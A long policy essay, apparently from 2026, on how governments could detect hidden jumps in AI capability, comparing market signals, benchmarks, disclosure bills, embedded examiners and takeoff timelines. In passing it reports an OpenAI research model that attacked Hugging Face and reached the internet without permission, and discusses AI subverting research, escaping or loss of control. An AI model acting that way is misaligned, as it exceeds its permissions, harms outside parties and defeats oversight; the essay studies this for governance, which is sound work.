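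Bond prices may reflect what investors expect from AI as a whole. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studied 30 major model releases from four developers between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around the releases and stayed lower for weeks, especially when forecasters took a release as good news about the pace of progress. Yet *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) points out that theory predicts the opposite. People who expect either enormous wealth or human extinction have less reason to save, which should push long-term interest rates up. Officials can't infer much from a change in yields if economists can't agree on which direction a breakthrough should move them. Andrews and Farboodi also measured reactions to releases, which come too late to reveal a hidden model.

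Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, can reveal inside information early. In December 2025 a few accounts on the site Polymarket bet that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them, according to Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. OpenAI later fired an employee over the use of confidential information in prediction markets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, quoting Wired, also reports that the data company Unusual Whales has flagged 77 suspicious bets on OpenAI events since March 2023. Some of these traders may have been lucky. The flagged bets were also about release dates, so similar bets would not reveal a model that the developer never releases.

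### Test scores and published proofs

Benchmark trends measure capability more directly, but outsiders need results from several models to be confident that a trend has broken. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.5 a score of 158.2 on its Capabilities Index, with an interval from 155.4 to 165.8, which spans nearly nine months of ordinary progress. The index did not break from its earlier trend until November 2026, more than eight months after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos. It also usually lacks scores for models that outsiders cannot test. For example, Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, which the company announced in May, as unreleased and without a score.

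Published results can reveal something about a developer's internal models. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* describes how, in November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s. A week later Anthropic published its internal model's findings on lattice cryptography. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that on 4 December OpenAI released six papers in which an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in topology.

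A correct proof from an unreleased model sets a minimum for what that model can do, and outsiders can check the proof by computer without trusting the company. They could then give the same problem to the best released models. If those all failed, the unreleased model would probably be better, although it might only have had more computing time or more human help. Outsiders would have to run this test soon after the proof was published, because later models may have been trained on it.

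Even an astonishing proof doesn't show when the model first became capable of it or how often the model failed at similar problems. A model that is brilliant at mathematics may also be mediocre at AI research. The company chooses when to publish, too. OpenAI and Anthropic wanted credit for these results, but a developer that wanted to hide its best model could keep the proofs unpublished.

### Better algorithms on the same computers

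Suppose a developer with the equivalent of a million H100s discovers a training method that needs half as much computing power. For training, this is equivalent to adding another million chips. At the average efficiency of OpenAI's computers in late 2025, those extra chips would need about 1.1 gigawatts, and by Epoch AI's rule of thumb they would cost about $41 billion to buy and house. Satellite images would show the construction, whereas the new method might be a few pages of code and would not change how the data centre looks.

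| Sign | What it can reveal | When it appears | Would better algorithms alone change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and permits | Where large training runs could happen | Often before the site opens | No |
| Chip sales and use | Roughly how much computing power a developer has | Months late | No |
| Chips moved to research | A change in priorities | Unpredictable | Only if the developer also moves chips |
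| Hiring, silence and security | That something may have changed | Unpredictable | Perhaps |
| Press leaks | A particular model | After 30 days for Mythos | If somebody talks or makes a mistake |
| Share and bond prices | Investors' reactions | Usually after public news | Usually after public news |
| Prediction markets | A release date | Days before release | Only if a release is coming |
| Benchmark trends | Faster progress | After release | Only after release |
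| Published results | A minimum level of ability | When the developer chooses | If the developer publishes |

A better algorithm doesn't change the signs that outsiders can measure best, such as new hardware. A software-driven takeoff would need little new hardware, so it might give outsiders no visible warning, as Stix and colleagues caution.

Chip counts already miss some improvements. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. An observer who tracked only raw computing capacity would have missed the remaining growth, a factor of about 1.8.

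A takeoff might still become visible if experiments needed a lot of computing power. The developer would then want every chip it could get, and might cut off customers or rent more data centres. But new chips take weeks or months to install, so outsiders could count them only well after the gain. One large training run might not stand out either. Epoch AI found that final training runs used only a small share of research computing at the three developers it studied, including OpenAI.

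### How much a sighting proves

Suppose an observer has a sign that appears in 80% of the months when some developer makes a hidden jump in capability, and in 10% of the months when none does. If jumps happen in 2% of months, the chance that a sighting is real is

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.8}{0.02 \times 0.8 + 0.98 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.016}{0.114} \approx 14\%$$

Over 1,000 months, the observer would see the sign in 16 of the 20 months with a jump and in 98 of the 980 months without one. About six out of seven sightings would be false alarms, even though this sign is far better than most in the table.

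A second sign of the same quality helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. Both would appear in 64% of months with a jump but in only 1% of months without one, so the chance rises to

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.8^2}{0.02 \times 0.8^2 + 0.98 \times 0.1^2} \approx 57\%$$

An observer who waited for both signs would miss 36% of the jumps.

Signs are rarely independent because one event can set off several of them. After the Mythos leak, an observer could have collected a press report, falling shares in several security companies and a bank's research note, all stemming from the same unsecured draft. An ordinary product launch can also bring new hiring, heavier computer use and excited investors in the same month. If the second sign appeared in half of the months when the first was a false alarm, instead of a tenth, seeing both would raise the chance of a real capability gain only to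 about 21%. Estimates of computing power can share mistakes too, because Epoch AI uses its figures on chip ownership to estimate what is inside data centres.

The result also depends on how common jumps are. Mythos and Astra both appeared within the first eight months of 2026, so a 2% monthly chance of a jump may be too low. At 10%, a single sighting would correctly indicate a jump about 47% of the time.

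For a purely algorithmic gain, however, 80% is far too high an estimate of how often the sign appears. Suppose it appears in 15% of months with such a gain and 10% of months without one, and that gains occur in 2% of months. An observer would then learn almost nothing from it, because seeing the sign would raise the probability of a gain from 2% to only 3%, and not seeing it would lower the probability to 1.9%.

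## Proposals for earlier warning

A better algorithm changes little that outsiders can measure. Most proposals for earlier warning would therefore require more reporting from developers or place observers inside the company.

### Reports on automated research

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, wants developers to tell the government how much of their research AI does. The blueprint in ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* adapts the reports that US public companies file with their regulator every quarter and after important news. A developer would send a confidential report each quarter, and a notice within four business days of discovering a material change in how far AI has automated its research. The main figures would have to be ones an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power used for autonomous work. The developer's own estimates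 would only supplement them.

The notice would remove the waiting time and most of the filing time. Four business days are at most six calendar days, barring holidays. In the invented example where the model improved on 3 March, staff took 14 days to recognise the gain and the quarterly report arrived on day 48. A notice would arrive by day 20 and cut the total delay from 69 days to 41. If staff had recognised the gain on 1 April, just after the quarter ended, a notice would cut the delay from 160 days to 56.

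These savings depend on the developer agreeing that the change is material. General Motors put off a similar decision for 20 months. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, by Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, also uses materiality as a filter, for AI incidents that companies would report to investors. It focuses on material effects rather than abstract capabilities, so a hidden gain that had not yet affected the business could go unreported. ARI leaves the detailed measurement rules to the regulator, which could set a numerical threshold to replace the company's judgement.

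A model can also become much better at hacking without changing how its developer does research. To cover this, ARI separately proposes requiring each developer's safety framework to state when the company will notify federal authorities about hacking, weapons of mass destruction and three other kinds of risk. The government would set minimum standards for the frameworks.

Companies could report accurate but misleading figures. If one engineer approves 960 AI-written changes in an eight-hour day, the company can truthfully report that a human reviewed every change, even though the reviews averaged 30 seconds each. ARI anticipates this by asking whether the volume and speed of the work still allow a proper assessment. An official could answer that question from the time stamps, but would need access to them.

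Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures and consider how hard each would be to collect and how much it would reveal to rivals. They recommend four for confidential reports to governments:

- how far AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, such as launching a training run;
- how often AI systems try to subvert research, and how seriously;
- how the company divides its computing power among research activities;
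- computing costs as a share of all research spending.

The spending share, for example, can mislead. A company that spends $6 billion on computing and $2 billion on researchers has a computing share of 75%. If computing costs triple, the share rises to 90%, whether the money pays for automated researchers or for one very large training run. A better algorithm on the same chips might not change the share at all.

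Another of the 14 measures looks more useful for detecting a capability gain. It tracks how much less computing power a given test score requires than it did a year earlier. A training method that halves the requirement would change this figure even if the company bought no chips. However, developers may have to train extra models to calculate it, and it measures the computing power needed to reach a known level rather than how good their best model is.

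Chan and colleagues suggest that governments might receive only industry-wide totals, to limit leaks. However, totals would obscure a sudden gain at a single company. If one of five similar companies doubled its figure, the total would rise by only 20%, and officials would not know which company to contact.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) raises a different objection, that nobody has decided what value of these metrics indicates too much risk. Anthropic and OpenAI have published several such figures, but neither has proposed a level at which it would limit automation. The missing threshold matters less for detection, because officials can see that a number has jumped without agreeing on what level is dangerous.

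IFP wants companies to publish much of this information voluntarily and opposes a legal duty to do so. It would require public disclosure only of how companies manage risk. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups objected that voluntary transparency lets companies decide what to disclose. That objection is decisive for a hidden gain, since a company that wants to keep the gain secret can choose not to publish.

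In August, Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, proposed collecting some of these figures through federal testing agreements. In *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they complained that the government cannot reliably tell when companies' internal capabilities increase suddenly. Their House bill, the *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), would bar NIST, CAISI's parent agency, from agreeing to test a developer's model before deployment unless the developer promised to disclose, on request, how much AI had helped to build it. NIST would also have to test how well the model does AI research by itself.

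This would mainly shorten understanding time, by helping testers interpret a model they already had. A company that signed no agreement would have no obligations under the bill, and a model with no planned deployment might never reach the testers. The bill could also backfire, because if a developer refused the disclosure clause, NIST could not sign the agreement and officials would lose their early look at the model.

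### Incident bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act would create a federal version of the state reporting rules. According to IFP, developers would have to report critical safety incidents to federal officials within 72 hours, including those that involve internal use, and periodically send the Commerce Department a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks of using their models internally. Unless the bill defines an incident more broadly than the states do, developers would not have to report a capability gain alone until the next summary. But the summary would go to the department that contains CAISI, whose testers know what questions to ask developers.

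The AI Incident Reporting Act comes closer to requiring reports of capability gains. IFP quotes a provision covering internal models that, "when unprompted", have shown they can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), which apparently concerns the same bill, describes a duty to report dangerous capabilities. Developers would then have to report the hypothetical model that can do a year's research in a month, even if it harmed nobody.

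The wording could make this duty too narrow or too broad. Models usually do research when somebody asks them to, so a developer might argue that its model has never accelerated research "unprompted". If officials read "unprompted" loosely, today's models probably qualify already, since METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Every developer would then file a report immediately, and officials would still need a way to spot the next jump.

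| Proposal | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Part of the delay it shortens most | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARI's blueprint | The end of a quarter, or a material change in automation | A federal regulator | Waiting | A proposal, not a bill |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | A request during testing | NIST | Understanding | In a House committee in early September |
| FRONTIER Act | An incident, or a scheduled date | Federal officials, including the Commerce Department | Understanding | In two House committees in early September |
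| AI Incident Reporting Act | An incident, or a listed dangerous ability | The federal government | Waiting | Introduced in June |

The FRONTIER Act was introduced on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) and the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act on 27 August (OurCongress, *H.R. 10180*, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will die. Senators also proposed a disclosure measure that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce (Gold, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, 2026). Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models but would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). If such a law removed California's quarterly summaries without requiring something similar, officials could have less warning than they do now.

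The proposals largely exempt smaller firms, which have reason to worry about the cost of these rules. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a House draft, would apply its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. ARI would cover a company that has used at least $10^{26}$ operations on a model and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. If reporting took five people at $500,000 each, it would cost 2.5% of the smallest covered company's training budget. ARI's spending test suits the problem better than a revenue test, which would exempt a rich laboratory that sells nothing and keeps its best model for its own research.

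### What a useful report would contain

Officials could learn more from the existing reports if developers filled them in properly. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) is a guide meant to satisfy the Californian, New York and European rules together. It calls for each developer to make a safety case, a reasoned argument that its internal use of AI is acceptably safe. The case covers what a model could do, whether it would tend to act harmfully, and whether it would have the opportunity.

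The developer then checks whether a new internal system is riskier than anything it has released, for instance because it is more capable or has fewer safeguards. If the system also undermines the last safety case, the developer updates its report within 14 days. A quarterly report covers small changes that add up. Greater capability can by itself undermine a safety case, so a capability gain can trigger a report even when nothing has gone wrong.

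According to Delaney and colleagues, OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it in 2023. A report filed 14 days after internal use began would have reached officials more than five months before the launch. For Mythos, such a report would have been filed on 10 March, around the time Anthropic may have begun warning officials voluntarily.

The guide is voluntary, but if a developer wrote the 14-day rule into its published safety framework, California could fine the developer for breaking it. New York's office might impose a similar requirement by regulation.

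Charnock and colleagues identify four disclosures that are useful and fairly easy for companies to make. Two concern safeguards and the monitoring of bad behaviour. The other two, which would help more with detection, are how a company's internal models differ in ability from its public ones and what share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews. The table presents several fields from the two papers as entries that an official could check, using invented numbers.

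| Field | Entry | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a named research test, best internal and best public model | 62% and 41% | Run the test again with the same instructions and tools |
| Share of experimental computing power used on experiments that AI designed | 35%, up from 20% last quarter | Read the data centre's job records |
| Spending on running AI for research, compared with researchers' pay | 1.5 to 1 | Compare computing bills with the payroll |
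| Changes to the training process that a human expert reviewed | 40% | Sample the code records |
| Usual time that models work without human steering | Two days, up from five hours | Read the session logs |

An official could learn far more from this than from a vague sentence in a summary. Delaney and colleagues also want developers to explain any omissions and give enough detail for others to repeat the tests. But most of the checks require access to the company's records or its model, and Charnock and colleagues concede that reports are hard to verify without such access.

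They propose a report after every significant change in internal use, or every 90 days if that comes sooner, and admit that significant changes may be frequent. Suppose eight developers each send five notices a week and an expert needs two days to check one. Checking them all would occupy 16 experts full-time, about half the staff that CAISI's current funding could support. If officials began skimming, they could miss the important notice, as NHTSA did with complaints about ignition switches.

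A numerical trigger would reduce the number of notices. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by about 3.5 points a quarter. If a developer had to send a notice whenever its best internal model gained 3.5 points, officials would receive about one notice per developer each quarter at the ordinary pace, and one every nine days at a progress multiplier of 10. A company could still delay a notice by delaying the test, and a broad index can miss a jump in a single dangerous skill, so this trigger could supplement the quarterly report but not replace it.

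### People and meters inside the company

IFP wants CAISI to post staff inside frontier developers, where they could follow major research projects and internal deployments. ARI proposes a standing team of government examiners for each company, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. Under either proposal, an official could hear about a gain before anyone had drafted a report, as a resident nuclear inspector can. This could almost eliminate waiting and filing time, and could also shorten recognition time if the official saw the first surprising scores when the developer's staff did.

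Two officials at each of six companies would cost about $5.5 million a year, based on the cost of about $457,000 per head in IFP's budget for CAISI. This is modest by the industry's standards, but it is more than a third of CAISI's current funding.

A greater worry is capture, in which officials come to see things as the company does or hope to work there. ARI would rotate examiners and restrict moves between the government and the companies it examines. But with rotation, an examiner who needs three months to learn a company's systems and leaves after a year spends a quarter of the posting learning. Posted staff can also miss a project that few employees know about, like the OpenAI research model that attacked Hugging Face, so they would also need the records of every large computing job.

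Outside auditors could supply more people to examine developers. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that the FRONTIER Act would require independent audits of large developers. Some companies already give outsiders deep access. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment.

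An auditor that depends on the company it audits may not help officials much. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic itself commissioned the METR study from which it redacted evidence. ARI would route audit fees through a fund run by the regulator and limit how much of an auditor's income could come from one developer. Because ARI sees no healthy market of auditors yet, it would have the government do all the examinations at first. Krywko adds in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. An annual audit would mostly deter false reports. To shorten the delay, auditors would have to work in the company throughout the year and tell the government immediately when they found a large gain.

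Meters on computing equipment might show within hours that a developer had moved chips from serving customers to research, without relying on anyone's willingness to speak. IFP recommends that CAISI and industry develop ways to verify how data centres use their chips, and build one data centre that outsiders can verify completely. It also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor companies without their cooperation.

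Automated research may make meter readings harder to interpret, because a model uses chips in much the same way whether it writes code for the company's researchers or for customers. Meters could also miss a gain that comes from a better algorithm. Metering is therefore more useful for checking a company's reports than as the only means of detecting a gain. The technology is still at the prototype stage.

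### Anthropic's 14-day wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. He called this an experiment. The wait delays when the new model can help build the next one, but it gives the government no information.

Suppose AI is improving at 3 times the ordinary pace and a new model would raise that to 6 times. If the company starts using the model for research immediately, it makes 84 days of ordinary progress in the next 14 days, compared with 42 if it waits out those 14 days. The wait would be more useful with ARI's four-day notice. If both periods started on the same day, officials would be notified by day 6 and have at least eight days before the model began working on its successor.

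Without a notice, officials would be just as unaware as before. Anthropic also decides what counts as a new frontier model, so it could improve an existing one in small steps without starting the two-week wait. Its rivals have made no such promise and could use that time to catch up, which gives Anthropic a reason to abandon the experiment if competition intensifies. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* mentions a proposal by Lifland and colleagues for a mandatory wait, which would remove that disadvantage if it applied to every leading developer. To enforce it, officials would need records of when each model was first used to do research, and those records could also reveal a gain that the company had not reported.

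## Whether faster reporting would leave time to act

Officials would learn of a capability gain sooner if a rule required the company to notify them or if government staff worked inside it. Whether that would be soon enough depends on how the total detection delay compares with the time a government needs to respond.

### Adding up the delay

This calculation assumes that a developer takes 14 days to recognise a gain and officials take 14 days to understand it. Quarterly reporting adds an average of 45 days, because the developer doesn't report the gain until the quarter ends. If the developer must instead give notice of a material change within four business days, as ARI proposes, reporting adds at most about six calendar days. If officials have continuous access to the company's models and records, they don't have to wait for a report, and the calculation assumes that this access also halves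 the time for recognition and understanding.

| Rule | Recognition | Waiting and filing | Understanding | Total days | Progress hidden at a multiplier of 2 | At 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly report | 14 | 45 | 14 | 73 | 146 | 730 |
| Notice of a material change | 14 | 6 | 14 | 34 | 68 | 340 |
| Continuous access | 7 | 0 | 7 | 14 | 28 | 140 |

If AI progress ran at 10 times its ordinary pace, a government relying on quarterly reports would be unaware of about 24 months' worth of ordinary progress. The gap would be 11 months with the notice and five with continuous access. The quarterly figure leaves out the time needed to draft a report, and 20 days of drafting would lengthen the delay from 73 days to 93.

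Recognition and understanding account for 38% of the total delay under quarterly reporting, but 82% with a six-day notice period. Cutting that period to one day would save only five more days, while halving the time needed for recognition and understanding would save 14. Once deadlines are this short, earlier testing by developers and better training for officials would help more than a shorter deadline.

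The Hugging Face break-in gives measured values for both assumptions. OpenAI took nine days to connect the attack to its models, and officials needed at least 36 more days to get a full account. Those figures bring the totals to 90 days for a quarterly report, 51 for a notice and about 23 for continuous access. If the count starts in late May, when models first reached the internet without permission, recognition took 55 days and the totals rise to 136, 97 and about 46. A quiet gain might take more or less time than an attack with a victim, but the measured values suggest that allowing officials 14 days to understand it is optimistic.

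Nobody has measured how much time continuous access would save. If it eliminated only the time spent waiting and filing, the total would be 28 days, six fewer than with a notice. Most of its advantage therefore depends on whether the officials inside the company are skilled enough to speed up recognition and understanding.

### The condition for a useful warning

A warning is useful only if

$$D + A < L$$

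where $D$ is the detection delay, $A$ is the time a government needs to decide on a response and carry it out, and $L$ is the time from the gain until the situation can no longer be reversed.

Governments can respond very quickly when they only have to give an order. The US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June, three days after their launch, according to *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026). On the day the order arrived, Anthropic announced that it had to disable both models for all customers (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026).

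Officials may have acted before they understood the problem. Anthropic complained that the order gave no details of the government's concern. The company believed that officials had heard of a way round Fable's safeguards, but the demonstration it reviewed showed only a few minor, already known flaws. This is Anthropic's side of a dispute, but it shows how a government could shorten $A$ by investigating less before it acts.

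Responses that involve many agencies take longer. *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that on 10 June, 64 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, agencies' technology leaders still had no clear direction from the White House on how to get and use the model. Officials took about 60 days to write the voluntary testing framework that Trump ordered in June. Creating a capable agency takes far longer. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) estimates that recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and designing flexible legal powers takes years.

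The last term, $L$, is the hardest to estimate because it depends on what becomes irreversible. A thief may copy a model's weights, or a model may spread to computers that nobody can find. Rivals can also set the deadline. In August, IFP estimated that Chinese organisations could widely deploy models as capable as Mythos by the end of 2026. That gave people 310 days from Mythos's first internal use to repair vulnerable software. Senior officials knew of the model by day 33 at the latest, which left at least 277 days. A 73-day delay would have left 237, so in this case the reporting rule would have mattered less than how fast people repaired their software.

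A takeoff could leave much less time. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses an example in which AI goes from fully automating coding to outperforming top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks in 1.5 years, or about 548 days. The table shows how many days would remain after detection if the situation became irreversible at the end of that period, or much sooner.

| Days until irreversible | Quarterly report | Notice | Continuous access |
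|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | None | None | None |
| 30 | None | None | 16 |
| 90 | 17 | 56 | 76 |
| 180 | 107 | 146 | 166 |
| 548 | 475 | 514 | 534 |

If officials have 90 days and can respond with an order that takes three days, even a quarterly report reaches them in time. If their response takes 60 days, only continuous access works, because the notice leaves them 56 days. If they have 180 days, a 60-day response works under any of the rules. If they first have to spend two years building an agency, none of the rules leaves enough time, even if they have 548 days.

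Governments can also lengthen $L$. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, recommend better protection for model weights, which would make a theft less likely to shorten the available time. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) focuses on where people use a model, what resources it can reach and what it is allowed to do. A company can change a model's permissions much faster than it can retrain the model, so restrictions of this kind could give officials more time to work out what has happened.

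### Middling speeds

Some people argue that slow progress gives society time to adapt and fast progress does not. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out this argument without endorsing it overall. Relatedly, Winter and Bullock think that preparation would be mostly redundant if AI progress levelled off and might not be enough if the danger were already imminent. The same reasoning suggests that reporting rules matter most at intermediate speeds, because officials would find out in time anyway during a slow takeoff, and any report would come too late in one that lasted days.

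The condition for a useful warning makes this argument more exact. Replacing a slow rule with a faster one turns failure into success only if

$$A + D_{\text{fast}} < L < A + D_{\text{slow}}$$

If the response takes 60 days, receiving a notice instead of a quarterly report changes the outcome only if the situation becomes irreversible between day 94 and day 133. A faster or slower response would shift this 39-day window but not change its length. If the situation were equally likely to become irreversible on any day in the next two years, the chance of that happening within the window would be about 5%. Continuous access would widen the window to 59 days and raise the chance to 8%.

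These small percentages understate the value of earlier warning. Officials who would have had time to act anyway can use the extra 39 days to check the evidence or choose a less drastic response. The quarterly total also assumes that the gain appears in the summary, although neither California nor New York requires that. If it doesn't appear and officials learn of the gain only when the company releases the model after five months, the delay is about 164 days, including 14 days for officials to understand the gain. The notice would save 130 of those days.

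This also suggests that reports matter even when progress is slow, because slow progress gives officials more time only if somebody eventually tells them about it. General Motors' ignition switch did not change for years, and the regulator still missed the danger.

At the fast end, the middling-speeds argument treats a takeoff as if it had a single speed. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculate what might happen after AI takes over all AI research, if shortages of chips and data don't get in the way. In their example, software takes 4.5 months to double in quality the first time, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Nine doublings take

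$$4.5 \times \frac{1 - 0.76^9}{1 - 0.76} \approx 17 \text{ months}$$

By then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and a year's worth takes about five weeks. But the first three doublings take more than ten of the 17 months. Officials who received a quarterly report about the start of this process would have nearly 15 months left, enough time for most responses short of building an agency. The ninth doubling, however, takes only about 15 days, so even officials with continuous access would understand one doubling at about the time the next one finished.

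So a report can be useful in a fast takeoff if it covers the beginning. If the whole takeoff lasted only days, every rule in the table would still be too slow. The calculation is also a poor guide to how likely a fast takeoff is, because two of the three estimates of research returns behind it are so uncertain that they are also consistent with progress slowing down.

### Reports before a takeoff

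Winter and Bullock have another answer to the claim that reports would come too late. They argue that officials who start collecting information now will learn how to secure it, interpret it and share it with other agencies before an emergency, instead of having to learn once the danger is obvious. They also expect better-informed governments to respond less heavy-handedly.

In the formula, practice shortens the time officials take to understand and respond. If it cut understanding from 14 days to seven and response from 60 days to 30, officials would gain 37 days, almost as many as from replacing quarterly reports with a notice. Practice also requires little work from companies. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months.

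Evidence that practice has these effects is mixed. American car-safety officials received quarterly reports for years and still failed to understand how airbags worked. In the weeks before Fable 5's launch, US officials worked with Anthropic to test its safeguards, yet days later the government sent the company an order without details. Officials learn from reports, and can respond faster because of them, only if somebody reads them closely, asks questions and checks the answers.

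Exercises can supplement reports. In *Infinite Potential*, a series by the research organisation RAND, players respond to imagined AI crises. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs in which players acted as senior US national security officials. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players' advice in another scenario depended on how much time they thought they had after someone developed human-level AI. Players who believed that the first country to develop it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. Better information about the real pace of AI development could therefore change which response officials choose as well as how soon they act.

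*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) suggested borrowing methods from pandemic planning and counter-terrorism, where experts prepare for threats without knowing their exact form or timing. Stix and colleagues want companies and governments to agree on emergency procedures in advance. IFP wants CAISI to write guidelines that set thresholds for automated research and specify what should happen when a company crosses one. IFP thinks much of the benefit would come from the planning itself, even if nobody followed the guidelines exactly.

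### Transparency or limits

Chan and colleagues include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft as well as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Their first priority is visibility into automated research, but they don't think it would be enough, because progress during a takeoff would be too fast for ordinary policymaking. Governments would need to prepare their responses in advance and use the reports to decide when to act. Reports could also show whether shortages of chips, data or human labour were slowing research down.

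ARI would pair its reports with an emergency power to halt a model's development or internal use. An order would take effect at once, which could make $A$ almost zero, but it would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to uphold the order. Officials who issued an order on the day they received a notice would therefore have three days to prepare a case about a gain that might take them 14 days to understand. ARI's posted examiners, or earlier reports from the same company, could supply much of the evidence.

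The AI Futures Project wants governments to limit AI development itself. Axios' *First look* (2026) covers the group's separate plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group suggests several kinds of limit for the United States. One would require companies to use 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Another would let a company use a model for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier.

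The nine-month rule, which would bar a new model from helping to build its successor for about 270 days, would give officials much more time to act than faster reporting would. A quarterly report and a 60-day response take 133 days, so officials would learn of a capability gain and could act before the model helped build the next one. Companies would also probably release models before using them for research, which would let outsiders examine them first. The rule would slow a fast takeoff more than a slow one, so people who doubt that a takeoff will happen should expect it to cause little delay.

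But the rule would not stop people or older models from improving AI, and a new model could still escape or be good at hacking. To tell whether models were doing AI research, auditors would need to see how companies used them. Limits therefore require much of the access that transparency advocates want. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could order a simple pause with little preparation, but that more preparation would make limits more effective and less costly.

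A company can also slow down on its own. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei might extend the delay if the company's progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January, and that Anthropic urged the government to require pauses in training. The 42-day delay is slightly longer than the time a notice would save compared with a quarterly report. But a delay at one company may add very little to $L$ if its rivals don't slow down too.

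### If a fast takeoff is unlikely

People who doubt a fast takeoff think $L$ is long, so they see less need for hurried rules. They have serious arguments, several of which Chan and colleagues acknowledge. If the computing power needed for experiments grows in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion. Progress in fields such as biology may also depend on slow real-world experiments.

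Winter and Bullock notice that writers who want governments to leave AI to the market often assume, without saying so, that its abilities will not advance very far. They think few people would want private companies to develop something as powerful as a nuclear weapon without oversight. IFP is uncertain about a takeoff and supports measures that would cost little, or have other benefits, if the danger proved small. ARI adds that mandatory disclosure would produce evidence about whether automated research was speeding up or stalling, which should appeal to people who expect it to stall.

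People who doubt that progress will be fast have more reason to oppose broad limits than to oppose a short confidential report. If progress is slow, a quarterly report may be frequent enough, as long as the developer must include its best internal test results.

### What a government might do with early knowledge

Early notice could also cause harm. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) predicts that the US government may seek more control over AI development as it learns more about the consequences for national security. A US commission on China had already recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to human-level AI. A detailed report of a large capability gain could help persuade officials to start such a programme or take over the developer's model.

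In 2026, the Trump administration began to control who could use new AI models, though it did not seize any company's model. According to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026), it approved access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. These decisions may have been reasonable precautions, but a government can also use its control over access to reward its friends.

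A government can also use early knowledge for national advantage, as the US government may have done when it asked companies to keep new models from British testers. Chan and colleagues worry about a more dangerous case, in which one state turns a modest lead into a decisive military advantage. Rivals that expected this might threaten or attack that state first.

An earlier warning could lose its benefit if it set off a race. Suppose the situation would become irreversible after 548 days, and a notice tells officials of the gain 39 days sooner than a quarterly report would. If they respond by giving the company more chips and AI progress speeds up by 10%, the 548 days shrink to 498. That loss of 50 days outweighs the 39 gained, leaving the government 11 fewer days to act than if it had waited for the quarterly report.

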